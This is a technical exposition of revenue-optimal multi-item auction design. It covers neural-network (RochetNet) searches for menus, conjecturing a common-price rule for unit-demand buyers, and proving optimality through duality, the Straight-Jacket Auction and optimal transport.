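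A linear program on a grid is a more independent check, because it has no starting point and can't get stuck at a local optimum. With one buyer, two items and 20 possible values for each, there are 400 types of buyer and about 160,000 possible lies, which standard software can handle. However, the grid exaggerates revenue, because a price can exactly equal a buyer's value and leave that buyer with no gain. For example, if one item has possible values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all equally likely, a price of 0.5 sells to three buyers in five and earns 0.30. The optimum for a value uniform between 0 and 1 is 0.25. With 50 grid values, the program's revenue is 0.255.

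For a single item, rounding all values down gives a lower bound on revenue and rounding them up gives an upper bound. With several items, these bounds can fail because revenue can fall when values rise. The grid solution is therefore best used to check whether the network found the same offers and roughly the same regions. None of these checks can rule out a better menu that every run missed.

### What a faulty menu looks like

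The finished RochetNet mechanism always has sharp boundaries, because every buyer gets exactly one offer. If a plot shows a gradual change, it may be showing the softmax probabilities instead. If so, the blurred strip narrows as κ rises. Otherwise, the menu contains a series of lotteries that change in small steps from one offer to another.

Such a staircase may be a real feature of the optimum or an artifact of training. Suppose the menu in the uniform example also included the first item plus a 50% chance of the second, at a price halfway between 0.667 and 0.862. A buyer's gain from this lottery is the average of the gains from its two neighbours, so no buyer strictly prefers it. If training left it 0.001 too cheap, buyers whose value for the second item lies within 0.002 of 0.195 would choose it, provided they value the first item enough to buy at all, and they would appear as a thin stripe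 in the plot. If deleting the lottery does not reduce revenue, it probably doesn't belong in the conjecture.

Duplicate offers are harmless in the finished mechanism, since buyers take the cheapest copy, but they distort the simulated choices during training. In the softmax, c identical copies together have the same weight as one copy with its price cut by ln(c)/κ. For a hundred copies and κ = 1,000, this apparent discount is about 0.005, but the simulated buyer still pays the full price. The error is large enough to make an exact value such as 2/3 hard to recognize, so it's worth merging the duplicates and training the shorter menu again.

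It is normal for most offers in a long menu to end up with no buyers, and removing them changes nothing. But training can't easily bring an unused offer back into use. At κ = 1,000, an offer that is 0.02 worse than the best alternative for every buyer has a weight of about two in a billion, so its gradient is practically zero and it barely moves. If many offers get stuck this way early in training, the rest of the training in effect adjusts only a handful of offers, even in a network with 1,000.

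### Paths between local optima

Hertrich and colleagues' mode connectivity theorems (journal version 2025) help explain why training still succeeds so often. Their proof constructs a path that connects two menus without losing much revenue.

In one example of two disconnected maxima, a seller has one item and a buyer whose value is either below about 0.483 or above about 0.817, with equal density in both ranges. With a single offer, revenue has a local maximum of 0.167 at a price of 1/3 and a higher one of 0.225 at a price of 0.817. Between these prices, revenue drops to 0.133.

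With three offers, a menu can change gradually from the worse one to the better one without losing revenue. Suppose the buyer chooses an offer from each menu, and a fair coin then decides which choice counts. The buyer picks the best offer from each, so the seller earns the average of the two revenues, about 0.196. A single menu can reproduce this by listing every pair of choices as one offer: a 50% chance of the item for 0.167, a 50% chance for 0.408, or the item for certain for 0.575. No buyer takes the second offer, because the first gives the same chance for less. As the probability of using the better menu rises from 0 to 1, revenue rises steadily from 0.167 to 0.225.

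The theorem for practical menu sizes has a square root because the menu must hold all the pairs, and √(J + 1) options from each menu make J + 1 pairs.

The full path has five straight segments. The first raises the prices of rarely used offers until nobody takes them. If at most a share ε of buyers used them and no buyer's values add up to more than 1, this lowers revenue by at most ε. The second segment turns the unused offers into copies of used ones, which never lowers revenue. The third is the coin toss. The last two repeat the first two in reverse for the other menu.

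For very long menus, the second theorem replaces the first segment of the path with one that rounds every allocation probability down to a multiple of ε²/4 and cuts every price by a fraction ε/2. For ε = 0.1, this means rounding down to multiples of 0.0025 and a discount of 5%. Rounding alone could push a nearly indifferent buyer towards a much cheaper offer. The percentage discount takes more off expensive offers, which keeps that buyer from switching to a much cheaper one.

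In the uniform example, the bundle-only menu has two options and the optimal menu has four, counting the option of taking nothing. By the first theorem, a network with 15 offers is large enough to contain a path from the bundle-only menu to the optimal one along which revenue never falls, so selling only the bundle can't be an isolated peak in such a network.

Training could still stop there. The theorems concern true revenue, whereas training optimizes the blurred version. More importantly, revenue can stay constant along part of the path. Turning unused offers into copies prepares the menu for the coin toss but may not raise revenue by itself, so the gradient doesn't move the network in that direction.

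## Turning the learned rule into a conjecture for any number of items

A menu that passes these checks solves only one numerical problem. To form a conjecture for any number of items, a theorist has to decide which features of the menu would hold in other cases. Hashimoto and colleagues did this for a unit-demand buyer, starting from three training runs.

### Three training cases

The first case has two items with independent values uniform on [0,1]. The second also has two items, but the probability that an item's value is at most x is x^(1/2) for the first item and x² for the second, so their average values are 1/3 and 2/3. The third case has three items with values uniform on [1,2].

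Hashimoto and colleagues trained RochetNet on each case and plotted the probability of getting each item, from yellow for 0 to dark red for 1. The third case has three items, so they made two-dimensional plots by fixing the third item's value at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 and varying the other two. In all three cases, the colour changed where the buyer's highest value passed a certain level. They concluded that charging the same price for every item appeared to be optimal.

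With two items and a common price p, the buyer buys nothing in the square where both values are below p. Everywhere else, the buyer takes the item they value more, so the border between the two items runs along the diagonal. If the prices differed, the region where nothing sells would be a rectangle and the border would be off the diagonal. If a coin toss decided between the items, a strip of intermediate colour would appear along the border.

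The slices of the third case work the same way, with a best common price of about 1.455. The slice where the third item is worth 1.2 should have an empty square where the other two values are below 1.455. In the slices where the third item is worth 1.5 or 1.8, every buyer buys something. An even lottery over the three items would appear in these two slices as a patch around the point where all three values are equal.

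### From a picture to a price

The plots suggest the form of the menu but not a formula for the price. Once the form is fixed, the price is a one-variable problem. Suppose there are n items with independent values, and item j has the distribution function x^(a_j) on [0,1]. All the values are at most p with probability p^A, where A is the sum of the exponents a₁, …, a_n. A common price of p therefore earns p(1 − p^A), which is highest at

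p = (A + 1)^(−1/A).

Uniform values have an exponent of 1, so for n uniform items A is simply n. The third training case is outside this family because its values start at 1, but its best common price comes from the same kind of calculation:

| Training case | Best common price | Share of buyers who buy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values uniform on [0,1] | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.385 |
| Functions x^(1/2) and x² | 0.606 | 0.714 | 0.433 |
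| Three values uniform on [1,2] | 1.455 | 0.906 | 1.318 |

The theorist can check these figures against the network. If the trained menu for the second case had prices near 0.58 instead of 0.606, the guess about its form would probably be wrong.

The second case is also the most surprising, because the same price remains optimal even though the items differ. Hashimoto and colleagues call this strange. A seller with only the first item would charge 0.444 for it, and a seller with only the second would charge 0.577, so it would be natural to expect a seller with both to charge less for the first.

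A small change in one price shows why it is at least plausible. As in the additive example, raise the price of item 1 by a tiny amount ε, this time from a common price p. The seller gains ε from each buyer of item 1, a share (a₁/A)(1 − p^A) of the total, and loses p on the share εa₁p^(A−1) who stop buying. A few others switch to another item, but they pay almost the same as before. The total change in revenue is

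εa₁[(1 − p^A)/A − p^A].

The exponent a₁ appears only in A and as a factor outside the brackets, so the expression is zero at the same price for every item, even when the exponents differ. In the second training case, the gain and the loss are both ε/7 for the first item and 4ε/7 for the second.

Other differences between items break this balance. If one value is uniform on [0,1] and the other on [0,1.2], no common price satisfies both conditions. The best pair of prices is about 0.589 and 0.679, which earns 0.425, against 0.422 for the best common price. So a conjecture that simply allowed items to have different distributions would be too broad. The distributions in the power family differ in shape but all have the same highest value.

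The conjecture is that the common price (A + 1)^(−1/A) is optimal for any number of items and any positive exponents. This goes far beyond the evidence, since the two training runs from this family had only two items each.

### Why whole-number exponents come free

Hashimoto and colleagues give an argument that extends the conjecture from identical items to some non-identical ones without further computation. Suppose a seller has four items with values uniform on [0,1], and we already know that a common price is optimal for them. Now suppose the seller must sell items 1, 2 and 3 as a package.

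This restriction can't raise the optimal revenue, because anything the seller can do with the package is also possible without the restriction. The seller can still charge the common price, and a buyer who pays it takes either the package or item 4 and uses whichever item they like best. The seller earns as much as before, so the common price must also be optimal under the restriction.

The package is worth as much as its best item, so its value is at most x when all three items' values are at most x, and this happens with probability x³. The restricted problem is therefore the same as selling two items with distribution functions x³ and x. In both problems, the common price is 5^(−1/4), or about 0.669, and the revenue is about 0.535.

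Other groupings give every other combination of whole-number exponents. For example, ten uniform items can form packages of seven, two and one. The argument also explains why the price depends only on the sum of the exponents, since regrouping does not change the number of items.

The packaging argument does not cover an exponent of 1/2, because a package cannot contain half an item. The second training case could instead come from five items that each have the function x^(1/2), with one sold alone and the other four as a package. But that would require a proof that a common price is optimal for those five items, which does not follow from the uniform case. Fractional exponents therefore need a separate proof, and Hashimoto and colleagues give one for all positive exponents at once. The second run was a good choice because it tested the conjecture on a case that the packaging argument does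 not cover.

### Where the common price stops being optimal

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the common price is optimal for uniform values on [c, c + 1] only up to a threshold value of c, which is 1 for two items, about 1.31 for three and about 1.57 for four. This disproves the conjecture that it is optimal for every c, which the first and third cases might suggest because the common price appeared there for c = 0 and c = 1.

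The three-item run used c = 1, which is below the three-item threshold of 1.31. For two items, the threshold is exactly 1. At c = 2, the two-item case requires the coin toss in Pavlov's menu.

A lottery becomes worthwhile because the seller loses more from each missed sale as c rises, while the buyer's values for different items still differ by at most 1. With three items and c = 1.5, the best common price is about 1.904 and earns about 1.778. The seller could add a lottery that gives each item with probability 1/3, priced at 1.816. About 0.3% of buyers, who previously bought nothing, would then buy the lottery, adding 0.00557 to revenue. About 6% of buyers would switch to it from buying an item at the common price and each pay 0.088 less, which costs the seller 0.00548. The lottery therefore raises revenue by only about 0.0001.

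So the optimal menu at c = 1.5 is not a common price, but a training run could still converge to the common price and seem to confirm a false conjecture. With 32,768 simulated buyers, the standard error of estimated revenue is about 0.003, roughly thirty times the gain from this lottery. The gap of 0.020 for two items at c = 2 is much easier to detect.

It therefore makes sense to test the rule well beyond the range where it first appeared and then work back towards the point where it changes. Close to that point, an exact calculation is more reliable than another training run. As in the lottery example, the theorist can try to disprove the conjecture by adding one offer to the conjectured menu and calculating whether revenue rises.

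### Choosing which cases to try

A few well-separated runs can miss a change in the rule even if each of them finds the true optimum. Chen and Gui study a buyer who values two items together at k times the sum of their single values, with both single values uniform on [0,1]. At k = 1/2 the buyer is in effect unit-demand, and at k = 1 the buyer is additive. The optimal menu changes form as k rises:

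| k | Optimal menu |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | single items only |
| between 1/2 and 1 | single items and the bundle |
| 1 | single items and the bundle |
| slightly above 1 | the bundle and lotteries |
| above about 1.17 | the bundle only |

The cutoff of 1.17 comes from numerical simulation. A researcher who tried only k = 1/2, 1 and 2 would see three menus without lotteries and could easily conclude that lotteries are never needed.

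Extreme cases can mislead in the same way. *On Optimal Mechanisms in the Two-Item Single-Buyer Unit-Demand Setting* (Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari, 2017) solves the two-item problem for values drawn uniformly from ranges that start at the same c but may differ in width. When c is low, the seller posts a price for each item, and buyers with low values get nothing. As c rises, lotteries enter the menu. If the widths differ, the lotteries disappear when c is very high, and posted prices are optimal again. For widths of 1.2 and 1, the item with the wider range then costs c + 0.4 and the other costs c, so every buyer buys something.

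Changing one parameter at a time shows which change produces a new rule, but some rules appear only when several parameters change. *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting* (Thirumulanathan, 2026) studies an additive buyer whose values for the two items are independent and have densities that never fall. If the minimum values of both items are high enough, the seller should offer only the bundle. If one minimum is high and the other low, the seller should sell the items separately and price the item with the higher minimum at that minimum. A sweep that always raised both minimums together would miss the second rule.

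Experiments need to vary the number of items separately, because a pattern seen with two or three items can reverse with more. For a unit-demand buyer with uniform values, a common price is optimal for c up to a threshold that rises without limit as items are added. At c = 2, a common price is not optimal with two items, but it is with seven or more. For an additive buyer, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, for any number of items, selling only the bundle is optimal once c is high enough. But if c stays fixed and the number of items grows, bundling eventually stops being optimal.

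A conjecture should therefore state the range it covers. The runs at c = 0 and c = 1 were not enough to support the general claim that a common price is optimal for uniform values. A more careful conjecture is that, for each number of items n, a common price is optimal for uniform values on [c, c + 1] when c is at most some limit c_n, and that the limit for three items is at least 1. This version shows which cases to test next, and a single run can refute a proposed limit. The theorem has the same form and gives an exact equation for the limit.

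Sometimes the range of a conjecture has to stay vague. Thirumulanathan solves one three-item example for an additive buyer, with two values uniform on [0,1] and the third on [c₃, c₃ + 1], where c₃ is at least 3. The seller should charge c₃ for the third item and sell the other two as if they were the only items. From this example, Thirumulanathan conjectures that the problem splits in this way whenever the lowest possible value is low for two items and high for the third, but how low and how high these values must be is still open.

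### Plotting the upper bound

Hashimoto and colleagues also used computation to guess the other half of the proof, the dual solution. For two items, it consists of three functions of the buyer's values, called z, s₁ and s₂. When both values are uniform on [0,1], the bound is the average of z over the unit square.

They approximated these three functions both by solving the dual problem on a grid as a linear program and by training neural networks to represent them. The training minimised the bound while penalising violations of the constraints.

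The plots from both methods had simple geometric shapes, which Hashimoto and colleagues matched to formulas. In the exact solution, z depends only on the larger of the two values. It is zero on the square where nobody buys, then rises to 1 where the larger value is 1. The function s₁ is zero wherever the first item is more valuable, and s₂ is zero wherever the second is. Each feature has an obvious counterpart for n items, with the largest of n values replacing the larger of two. They first checked that the formulas gave the right revenue for n uniform items, then extended them to the power family.

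## Proving optimality with an upper bound on revenue

The numerical work gives a theorist two guesses. The first is a menu that may be optimal, and the second is a set of functions whose integral should be an upper bound on the revenue of every other menu. If the second guess is right, so is the first, and checking the second takes only calculus. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2018), in *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*, developed the technique for additive buyers. Hashimoto and colleagues adapted it to a buyer who can use only one item.

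### The argument for one item

Suppose there is one item and the buyer's value x is uniform on [0,1]. A mechanism with utility function u earns ∫(xu′ − u)dx. Integrating the first term by parts turns this into

u(1) − 2∫u dx.

Now take any continuous function z that is never negative, starts at z(0) = 0, reaches at least 1 at x = 1, and never has a slope above 2. The slope u′ is the probability of getting the item, so it is at most 1, and ∫z dx is therefore at least ∫zu′ dx. Integrating by parts again gives

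∫zu′ dx = z(1)u(1) − z(0)u(0) − ∫z′u dx ≥ u(1) − 2∫u dx,

and the right-hand side is the mechanism's revenue. The area under z is therefore an upper bound on the revenue of every mechanism, including ones that nobody has thought of.

The function z = x qualifies. The area under it is 1/2, the buyer's average value, so this proves only that the seller can't earn more than the item is worth on average. To get a smaller area, we can keep z at zero for as long as possible, until x = 1/2, and then raise it at slope 2, the steepest slope allowed. The region under z is now a triangle with base 1/2 and height 1, so its area is 0.25. A posted price of 1/2 earns exactly that, so it is optimal.

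### The dual problem for a unit-demand buyer

With n items, let item j's value range from L_j to H_j, and let f be the joint density. The dual problem uses nonnegative functions z, s₁, …, sₙ of the buyer's values and minimises ∫z(x)dx subject to three conditions:

- inside the range of values, Σ_j ∂(z − s_j)/∂x_j ≤ (n + 1)f + x·∇f;
- where x_j = L_j, z − s_j ≤ L_j f;
- where x_j = H_j, z − s_j ≥ H_j f.

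The function z corresponds to the constraint that the buyer's probabilities add up to at most 1, and s_j corresponds to the constraint that the probability of getting item j can't be negative. For one item with a uniformly distributed value and s₁ = 0, the conditions reduce to the ones above.

The proof of weak duality also follows the one-item case. Take any u whose slopes are nonnegative and add up to at most 1.

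1. Because of these limits on the slopes, ∫z dx is at least ∫Σ_j (z − s_j)(∂u/∂x_j)dx.
2. Integration by parts turns this into the values of (z − s_j)u at the upper edges minus those at the lower edges, minus ∫uΣ_j ∂(z − s_j)/∂x_j dx.
3. Since u is never negative, the three conditions let us replace z − s_j at the edges by x_j f, and the sum of slopes by (n + 1)f + x·∇f. The total can only fall.
4. Integrating by parts in the opposite direction turns the result into ∫(∇u·x − u)f dx, which is the revenue formula.

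The differences z − s_j must not jump upward anywhere inside the range. An upward jump amounts to an infinite slope, and checking the slopes only on either side of it would miss the violation.

### Why the proof can ignore convexity

None of these steps uses the convexity of u, although a truthful mechanism requires it. Without this requirement, the seller maximises over a larger set of functions, so the maximum revenue cannot fall. An upper bound for the larger problem is therefore also an upper bound for the original one.

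Without convexity, the bound can be too high to be useful. In the earlier example, the buyer's value is spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.4 or over 0.9 to 1, with equal probability, and the best truthful mechanism charges 0.9 and earns 0.45. If convexity is dropped, the seller can give the item to both groups and to nobody who reports a value in between. By the formula, low-value buyers then pay 0.3 and high-value buyers pay 0.8, for an expected revenue of 0.55. But a high-value buyer would claim to have a low value and pay 0.3 instead. The slopes alone rule out small lies, and convexity is needed to rule out this large one. No dual solution of this kind could give a bound below 0.55, so the method could not prove that 0.45 is optimal.

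Dropping the convexity constraint works when a convex u attains the upper bound. If every item has the same price p, the buyer's utility is u(x) = max(0, t − p), where t is the buyer's highest value, and this function is convex. If its revenue equals the bound from some dual solution, it is optimal in the relaxed problem and therefore in the original one. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias found that the optimal u is convex even without the constraint for a large class of distributions, including the uniform, but one can learn whether this holds only by completing the proof.

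### Two uniform items by hand

For two items with values uniform on [0,1], the density is 1, so the slope of z − s₁ in x₁ and the slope of z − s₂ in x₂ must sum to at most 3. Each difference must be at most 0 where its item is worth 0 and at least 1 where its item is worth 1. The candidate mechanism prices each item at 1/√3, or about 0.577, and earns expected revenue of about 0.385.

A first attempt sets the differences equal to x₁ and x₂, so z = t, the larger value, and s_j = t − x_j. The slopes add up to 2, which is within the limit of 3, so the solution is feasible. The bound is the average of t, which is 0.667. A better attempt keeps each difference at zero until its item is worth 1/3 and then raises it at slope 1.5, which lowers the bound to 0.519. Both bounds are valid, but they are too far above 0.385 to rule out a much better mechanism. The second attempt uses only half the allowed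 slope wherever only one value is above 1/3, because the total there is 1.5.

The solution that Hashimoto and colleagues found wastes nothing where the buyer buys. It sets

z = (3t − 1/t)/2 when t is above 0.577, and z = 0 otherwise,

with s_j = z(1 − x_j/t). The difference z − s_j is then simply zx_j/t.

To check the slope condition, suppose item 1 is the more valuable, so that t = x₁. Then s₁ is zero, and z − s₁ has slope (3 + 1/t²)/2 in x₁. The other difference is zx₂/t, whose slope in x₂ is z/t, or (3 − 1/t²)/2. The terms in 1/t² cancel and leave exactly 3:

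| Larger value t | z | Slope for the more valuable item | Slope for the other item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 2.889 | 0.111 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.336 | 2.520 | 0.480 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.575 | 2.281 | 0.719 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 2.117 | 0.883 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Below the price, all the functions and their slopes are zero. At the edges, zx_j/t is 0 when x_j = 0 and 1 when x_j = 1, because t and z are then both 1. The formula for z gives zero at t = 1/√3, so the functions are continuous there, and all the conditions hold.

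The bound is the average of z over the square. The larger of two uniform values has density 2t, so the average is

∫ (3t − 1/t)/2 · 2t dt = ∫ (3t² − 1)dt = [t³ − t],

taken from p = 0.577 to 1. This equals p − p³ = p(1 − p²), or 0.385. It is also the candidate's revenue, since the buyer pays p with probability 1 − p². No lottery, pair of different prices or longer menu can earn more.

The two numbers agree only if every inequality in the weak duality proof holds with equality for this u. So z can be positive only where the buyer is certain to get an item, s_j can be positive only where item j has probability zero, and the slope limit must bind wherever the buyer gains anything. These conditions are called complementary slackness, and they can also be used before the proof to predict much of the dual solution from the menu. With a common price, z should be zero on the square where nobody buys,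 and s₁ should be zero wherever the buyer takes item 1, as was the case in the plots.

### The theorem for the power family

The same steps work for n independent items when item j has the distribution function x^(a_j) on [0,1]. Let A be the sum of the exponents and t the largest of the n values. The density f is a product of powers of the values, so x·∇f = (A − n)f. The slope limit (n + 1)f + x·∇f therefore simplifies to (A + 1)f, where the coefficient of f depends on the exponents only through their sum.

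Try z = g(t)f for some function g, again with s_j = z(1 − x_j/t). The slopes of the differences add up to

[g′(t) + (A − 1)g(t)/t] f.

If this is to equal (A + 1)f, and g(1) is to be 1, there is only one possible g:

g(t) = [(A + 1)t − t^(1−A)]/A.

This function is negative for small t and turns positive at t = (A + 1)^(−1/A). This is the conjectured price, even though the slope condition does not refer to the menu. Below that point, the solution replaces g with zero, which keeps z nonnegative and still satisfies the slope condition.

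At the upper edge, x_j = 1, so t = 1 and z − s_j equals f, as required. At the lower edge, z − s_j is zero. An exponent below 1 makes the density f infinite there, but z − s_j contains the product x_j f, which still goes to zero.

For the bound, note that all n values are below t with probability t^A, so t has density At^(A−1). The integral of z is therefore

∫ g(t)At^(A−1)dt = ∫ [(A + 1)t^A − 1]dt = p(1 − p^A),

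with both integrals running from the price p to 1. A common price of p earns the same amount, which proves the theorem: for any number of items and any positive exponents, the common price (A + 1)^(−1/A) is optimal. In the training case with exponents 1/2 and 2, A is 2.5, and the bound is 0.433, the revenue at a price of 0.606. Fractional exponents needed no special treatment.

The form of the dual solution also suggests a second proof. Because each difference z − s_j is proportional to x_j, the functions in effect increase along straight lines through the origin, along which the ratios between the buyer's values are fixed. If the seller knew these ratios, only the overall level t would be unknown. In the power family, the probability that t is at most a given level is level^A, whatever the ratios are. The seller would then face a single-item problem with the same optimal price for all ratios.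 Since knowing the ratios would not change the price, a seller who doesn't know them can earn just as much. The triangle example earlier used the same reasoning for an additive buyer. The reasoning does not carry over to values uniform on [1,2], where the distribution of the level depends on the ratios.

### Searching for the dual functions by computer

The proof takes about a page once the formulas are known. Finding them is the hard part, and the linear program and the neural networks of Hashimoto and colleagues helped with it.

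The linear program replaces each slope with a difference between neighbouring grid points. Its unknowns are the values of z, s₁ and s₂ at every point, so a 50 by 50 grid has 7,500 of them. Both the bound and the conditions are linear in these unknowns, so standard software can find the minimum. The program is far smaller than one that searches for the mechanism directly, because it doesn't need a constraint for every pair of true and false reports.

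Unlike RochetNet, the neural networks do not satisfy their constraints by construction, so training has to enforce them. Hashimoto and colleagues used the augmented Lagrangian method. With a plain penalty, training can settle on a small violation. For example, if we minimise a number y that must be at least 1, with a penalty of 5 times the squared shortfall, the minimum is at y = 0.9, because a small violation reduces y by more than it adds to the penalty. The augmented Lagrangian adds a second term, a multiplier times the shortfall, and raises the multiplier after each round in proportion to the remaining shortfall. In this example, the multiplier rises from 0 to 1 after the first round, which moves the minimum to exactly y = 1.

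Even so, the trained functions are only a hint, because weak duality requires the conditions to hold at every point, whereas training tests them at sampled points and a linear program at grid points. Small violations matter because they tend to make the bound too low. If we multiply the exact z, s₁ and s₂ by 0.99, the slope condition still holds, and the only violation is that the differences reach 0.99 instead of 1 at the upper edges. The supposed bound is then 0.381, which is less than the revenue from the posted price.

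An approximate solution can still give a valid upper bound. For two uniform items, if z and the s_j are nonnegative and every other condition fails by at most ε, the weak duality proof bounds revenue by the integral of z plus 5ε. The 5ε appears because the buyer's gain u is at most 1 and multiplies an error of ε once inside the square and once on each of its four sides. With ε = 0.001 and an integral of 0.385, no mechanism could earn more than 0.390. But this requires proving that the errors stay within ε at every point, and it leaves a gap of 0.005. Real improvements can be much smaller than that. In the earlier example with three items and c = 1.5, a lottery that made the common price suboptimal was worth only 0.0001. A numerical solution for two items also proves nothing about three, whereas the formula for g leaves no gap and covers every n.

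A suboptimal dual solution can still prove a weaker result, such as an approximation guarantee. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) uses one to prove that, for an additive buyer with independent values, no mechanism earns more than 2.5 times the revenue of the better of item pricing and bundle pricing. The previous best factor was 5.2.

### The additive buyer and the Straight-Jacket Auction

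The original framework of Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias allows several bidders and correlated values. Each item's probability has its own upper limit of 1, so the dual has a separate function z_j for each item, and the bound is the sum of their integrals. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced these functions with a single z because a unit-demand buyer's probabilities share one limit.

For one additive buyer with n values uniform on [0,1], Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias simplify the problem further by also letting the seller choose negative probabilities. This removes every s_j and does not raise the optimum in the cases they solve. The goal is then to minimize the total volume under the functions z_j. Each z_j must rise from 0 to 1 as item j's value goes from 0 to 1, and the slopes may add up to at most n + 1 at any point.

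With two items, the best z₁ on its own would stay flat until x₁ = 2/3 and then rise with slope 3, and the best z₂ would do the same in x₂. Together they break the rule, because their slopes add up to 6 in the square where both values are above 2/3. That square has area 1/9, so the functions need another region of area 1/9 in which to rise. The natural place for it is a triangle next to the square, cut from the corner of the region where neither value reaches 2/3. A right triangle with equal legs and area 1/9 has legs of √2/3, and its long side lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = (4 − √2)/3. The space the dual functions need therefore gives both prices in the optimal menu, 2/3 for a single item and (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862, for the bundle.

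The Straight-Jacket Auction extends this rule to n items and sets its prices in order of bundle size, starting with single items. The price for r items is the one at which a buyer with r uniform values, and no value for the other items, buys something with probability r/(n + 1). These are the resulting prices:

| Items for sale | Any 1 | Any 2 | Any 3 | Any 4 | Any 5 | All 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
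| 2 | 0.667 | 0.862 | | | | |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.146 | 1.226 | | | |
| 4 | 0.800 | 1.317 | 1.581 | 1.601 | | |
| 5 | 0.833 | 1.431 | 1.817 | never sold | 1.986 | |
| 6 | 0.857 | 1.512 | 1.986 | 2.286 | never sold | 2.377 |

With five items, the rule would price a bundle of four at about 2.000, more than the price of all five, so nobody would buy four. The same happens to bundles of five when there are six items.

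Proving that these menus are optimal is much harder than in the unit-demand case. The best bundle price depends on the ratio between the values, so knowing that ratio would help this seller. An upper bound that assumes the seller knows it is therefore too high. For two items, the bound is 0.577, about 5% above the true optimum of 0.549. The dual functions also have no simple formula for more than two items.

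Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias therefore prove that suitable functions exist without writing them down, by treating the search as a matching problem. Each point where the buyer buys something has n + 1 units of slope to divide among the items, and the slope given to item j must total 1 along every line parallel to that item's axis. Such a division exists unless some set of points has more slope than the lines passing through it can absorb. In a finite problem this is Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings. It can fail for infinite sets, so they cut the region into small cubes and solve the finite version. They then use an approximate form of complementary slackness. With one bidder, if each condition fails by at most ε relative to the density, the revenue and the bound differ by at most (1 + 4n)ε. Finer cubes make ε as small as desired, so the approximation is enough to prove optimality.

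The remaining step is a geometric proof that the region where the buyer buys contains no overfull set of points. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias prove this for up to six items. They conjecture that the Straight-Jacket Auction is optimal for any number of items, and say that this step is essentially the only part of their proof that doesn't extend.

### Seven items and beyond

It was at first unclear whether prices satisfying the rule existed for seven or more items. Joswig, Klimm and Spitz (2021), in *Generalized permutahedra and optimal auctions*, computed them for up to 12 items by solving systems of polynomial equations. They also found that the 2018 paper's proof that the prices are submodular (each further item adds no more to the price than the one before) ends with a reversed inequality. The error seems harmless for up to six items, because one can confirm the property from the price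 table.

Joswig and colleagues also prove a partial version of the conjecture for any number of items. They show that the Straight-Jacket Auction earns the most revenue among menus that have no lotteries, treat all items alike and have submodular prices. The result may fail if another menu in this class meets the first-order conditions for an optimum and satisfies one of the submodularity inequalities with equality. Even if no such menu exists, the result does not rule out that a menu with lotteries could earn more.

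The full conjecture still appears to be open. In August 2026, Thirumulanathan cited Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias's solutions for up to six items as the exact results for uniform values on [0,1].

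## Proving exactly when a mechanism is optimal

A matching upper bound proves that a mechanism is optimal, but failing to find one does not prove that the mechanism is suboptimal. The theorist may have missed the right dual solution, or there may be none because the dual problem ignores the convexity of u, as in the earlier example with two groups of buyers. A theorist who suspects that a common price stops being optimal above c = 1 could try to prove it by finding a better menu at every higher c. The alternative is to use a dual problem with strong duality, meaning that its lowest bound always equals the optimal revenue. A mechanism is then optimal if and only if some dual solution matches its revenue, so proving that no such solution exists proves that the mechanism is not optimal.

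Daskalakis and colleagues proved strong duality for an additive buyer and any number of items. Their dual problem is about moving weight between buyers with different values.

### Revenue as a weighted total of buyers' gains

The revenue formula contains both u and its slopes. Integration by parts removes the slopes and leaves

revenue = ∫ u dμ,

where μ, the transformed measure, gives each set of possible values a weight that may be positive or negative. For one item with a value uniform on [0,1], the earlier calculation gave u(1) − 2∫u dx. The weight is therefore +1 at x = 1 and −2 spread evenly over the interval. Daskalakis and colleagues add another +1 at x = 0, which makes the weights sum to zero. This does not affect the optimum, where the lowest-value buyer gains nothing.

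The weight of a group of buyers is the rate at which revenue changes when the mechanism gives that group slightly more utility, u. Raising u reduces revenue in the middle of the interval but increases it at the top, where x = 1. This is because u can be higher at x = 1 alone only if it rises more steeply just below that point, and a steeper slope means a higher probability of sale.

### Moving weight from buyer to buyer

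The dual problem bounds ∫u dμ without knowing u. It moves the positive weight around until it has cancelled all the negative weight. Two kinds of move are free:

- raising positive weight to a point where no value is lower;
- spreading positive weight out while keeping its average position the same.

Because u is convex and never falls as values rise, these moves never decrease the integral of u. If they turn a measure β into a measure α, then α convexly dominates β, meaning ∫u dα ≥ ∫u dβ for every convex, nondecreasing u.

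For an additive buyer, moving one unit of positive weight at x down to a unit of negative weight at y costs the sum of |x_j − y_j| over all items. Together, the two units contribute u(x) − u(y) to revenue, which is at most this cost because no slope of u exceeds 1. The total cost of any plan that cancels all the weight is therefore an upper bound on revenue. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) describes the procedure as a sweep followed by transport.

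In the one-item example, the unit of weight at 0 moves up to cancel the negative weight between 0 and 1/2. The unit at 1 moves down by 1/4 on average to cancel the rest, between 1/2 and 1. Only downward movement counts, so the plan's total is 0.25, which equals the revenue from a price of 1/2.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the minimum cost of a plan equals the revenue of the best mechanism, provided the values have an upper limit and a smooth density. Their proof adapts a classical result about moving mass at minimum cost. The bound is exact because the plan can spread weight at no cost, which is the dual counterpart of the convexity of u. If raising weight were the only free move, the problem would give the weaker bound of Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias, which ignores convexity.

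### A lottery that needs the spreading step

The weaker bound is too high for the buyer in the earlier lottery example, whose values are uniform between 4 and 16 for the first item and between 4 and 7 for the second. Without convexity, the seller could earn more than with the best menu, which offers both items for 12, or the second item plus a 50% chance of the first for 8.

The buyers who take the lottery value the first item below 8. In their region, the positive weight is 7/9, spread evenly along the top edge, where the second item is worth 7. The negative weight is also 7/9, but it is distributed differently across the columns. Of this, 1/9 is on the left edge, where the first item is worth 4, and the rest becomes denser as the value of the first item rises towards 8. Moving the positive weight straight down would therefore leave too much in some columns and too little in others.

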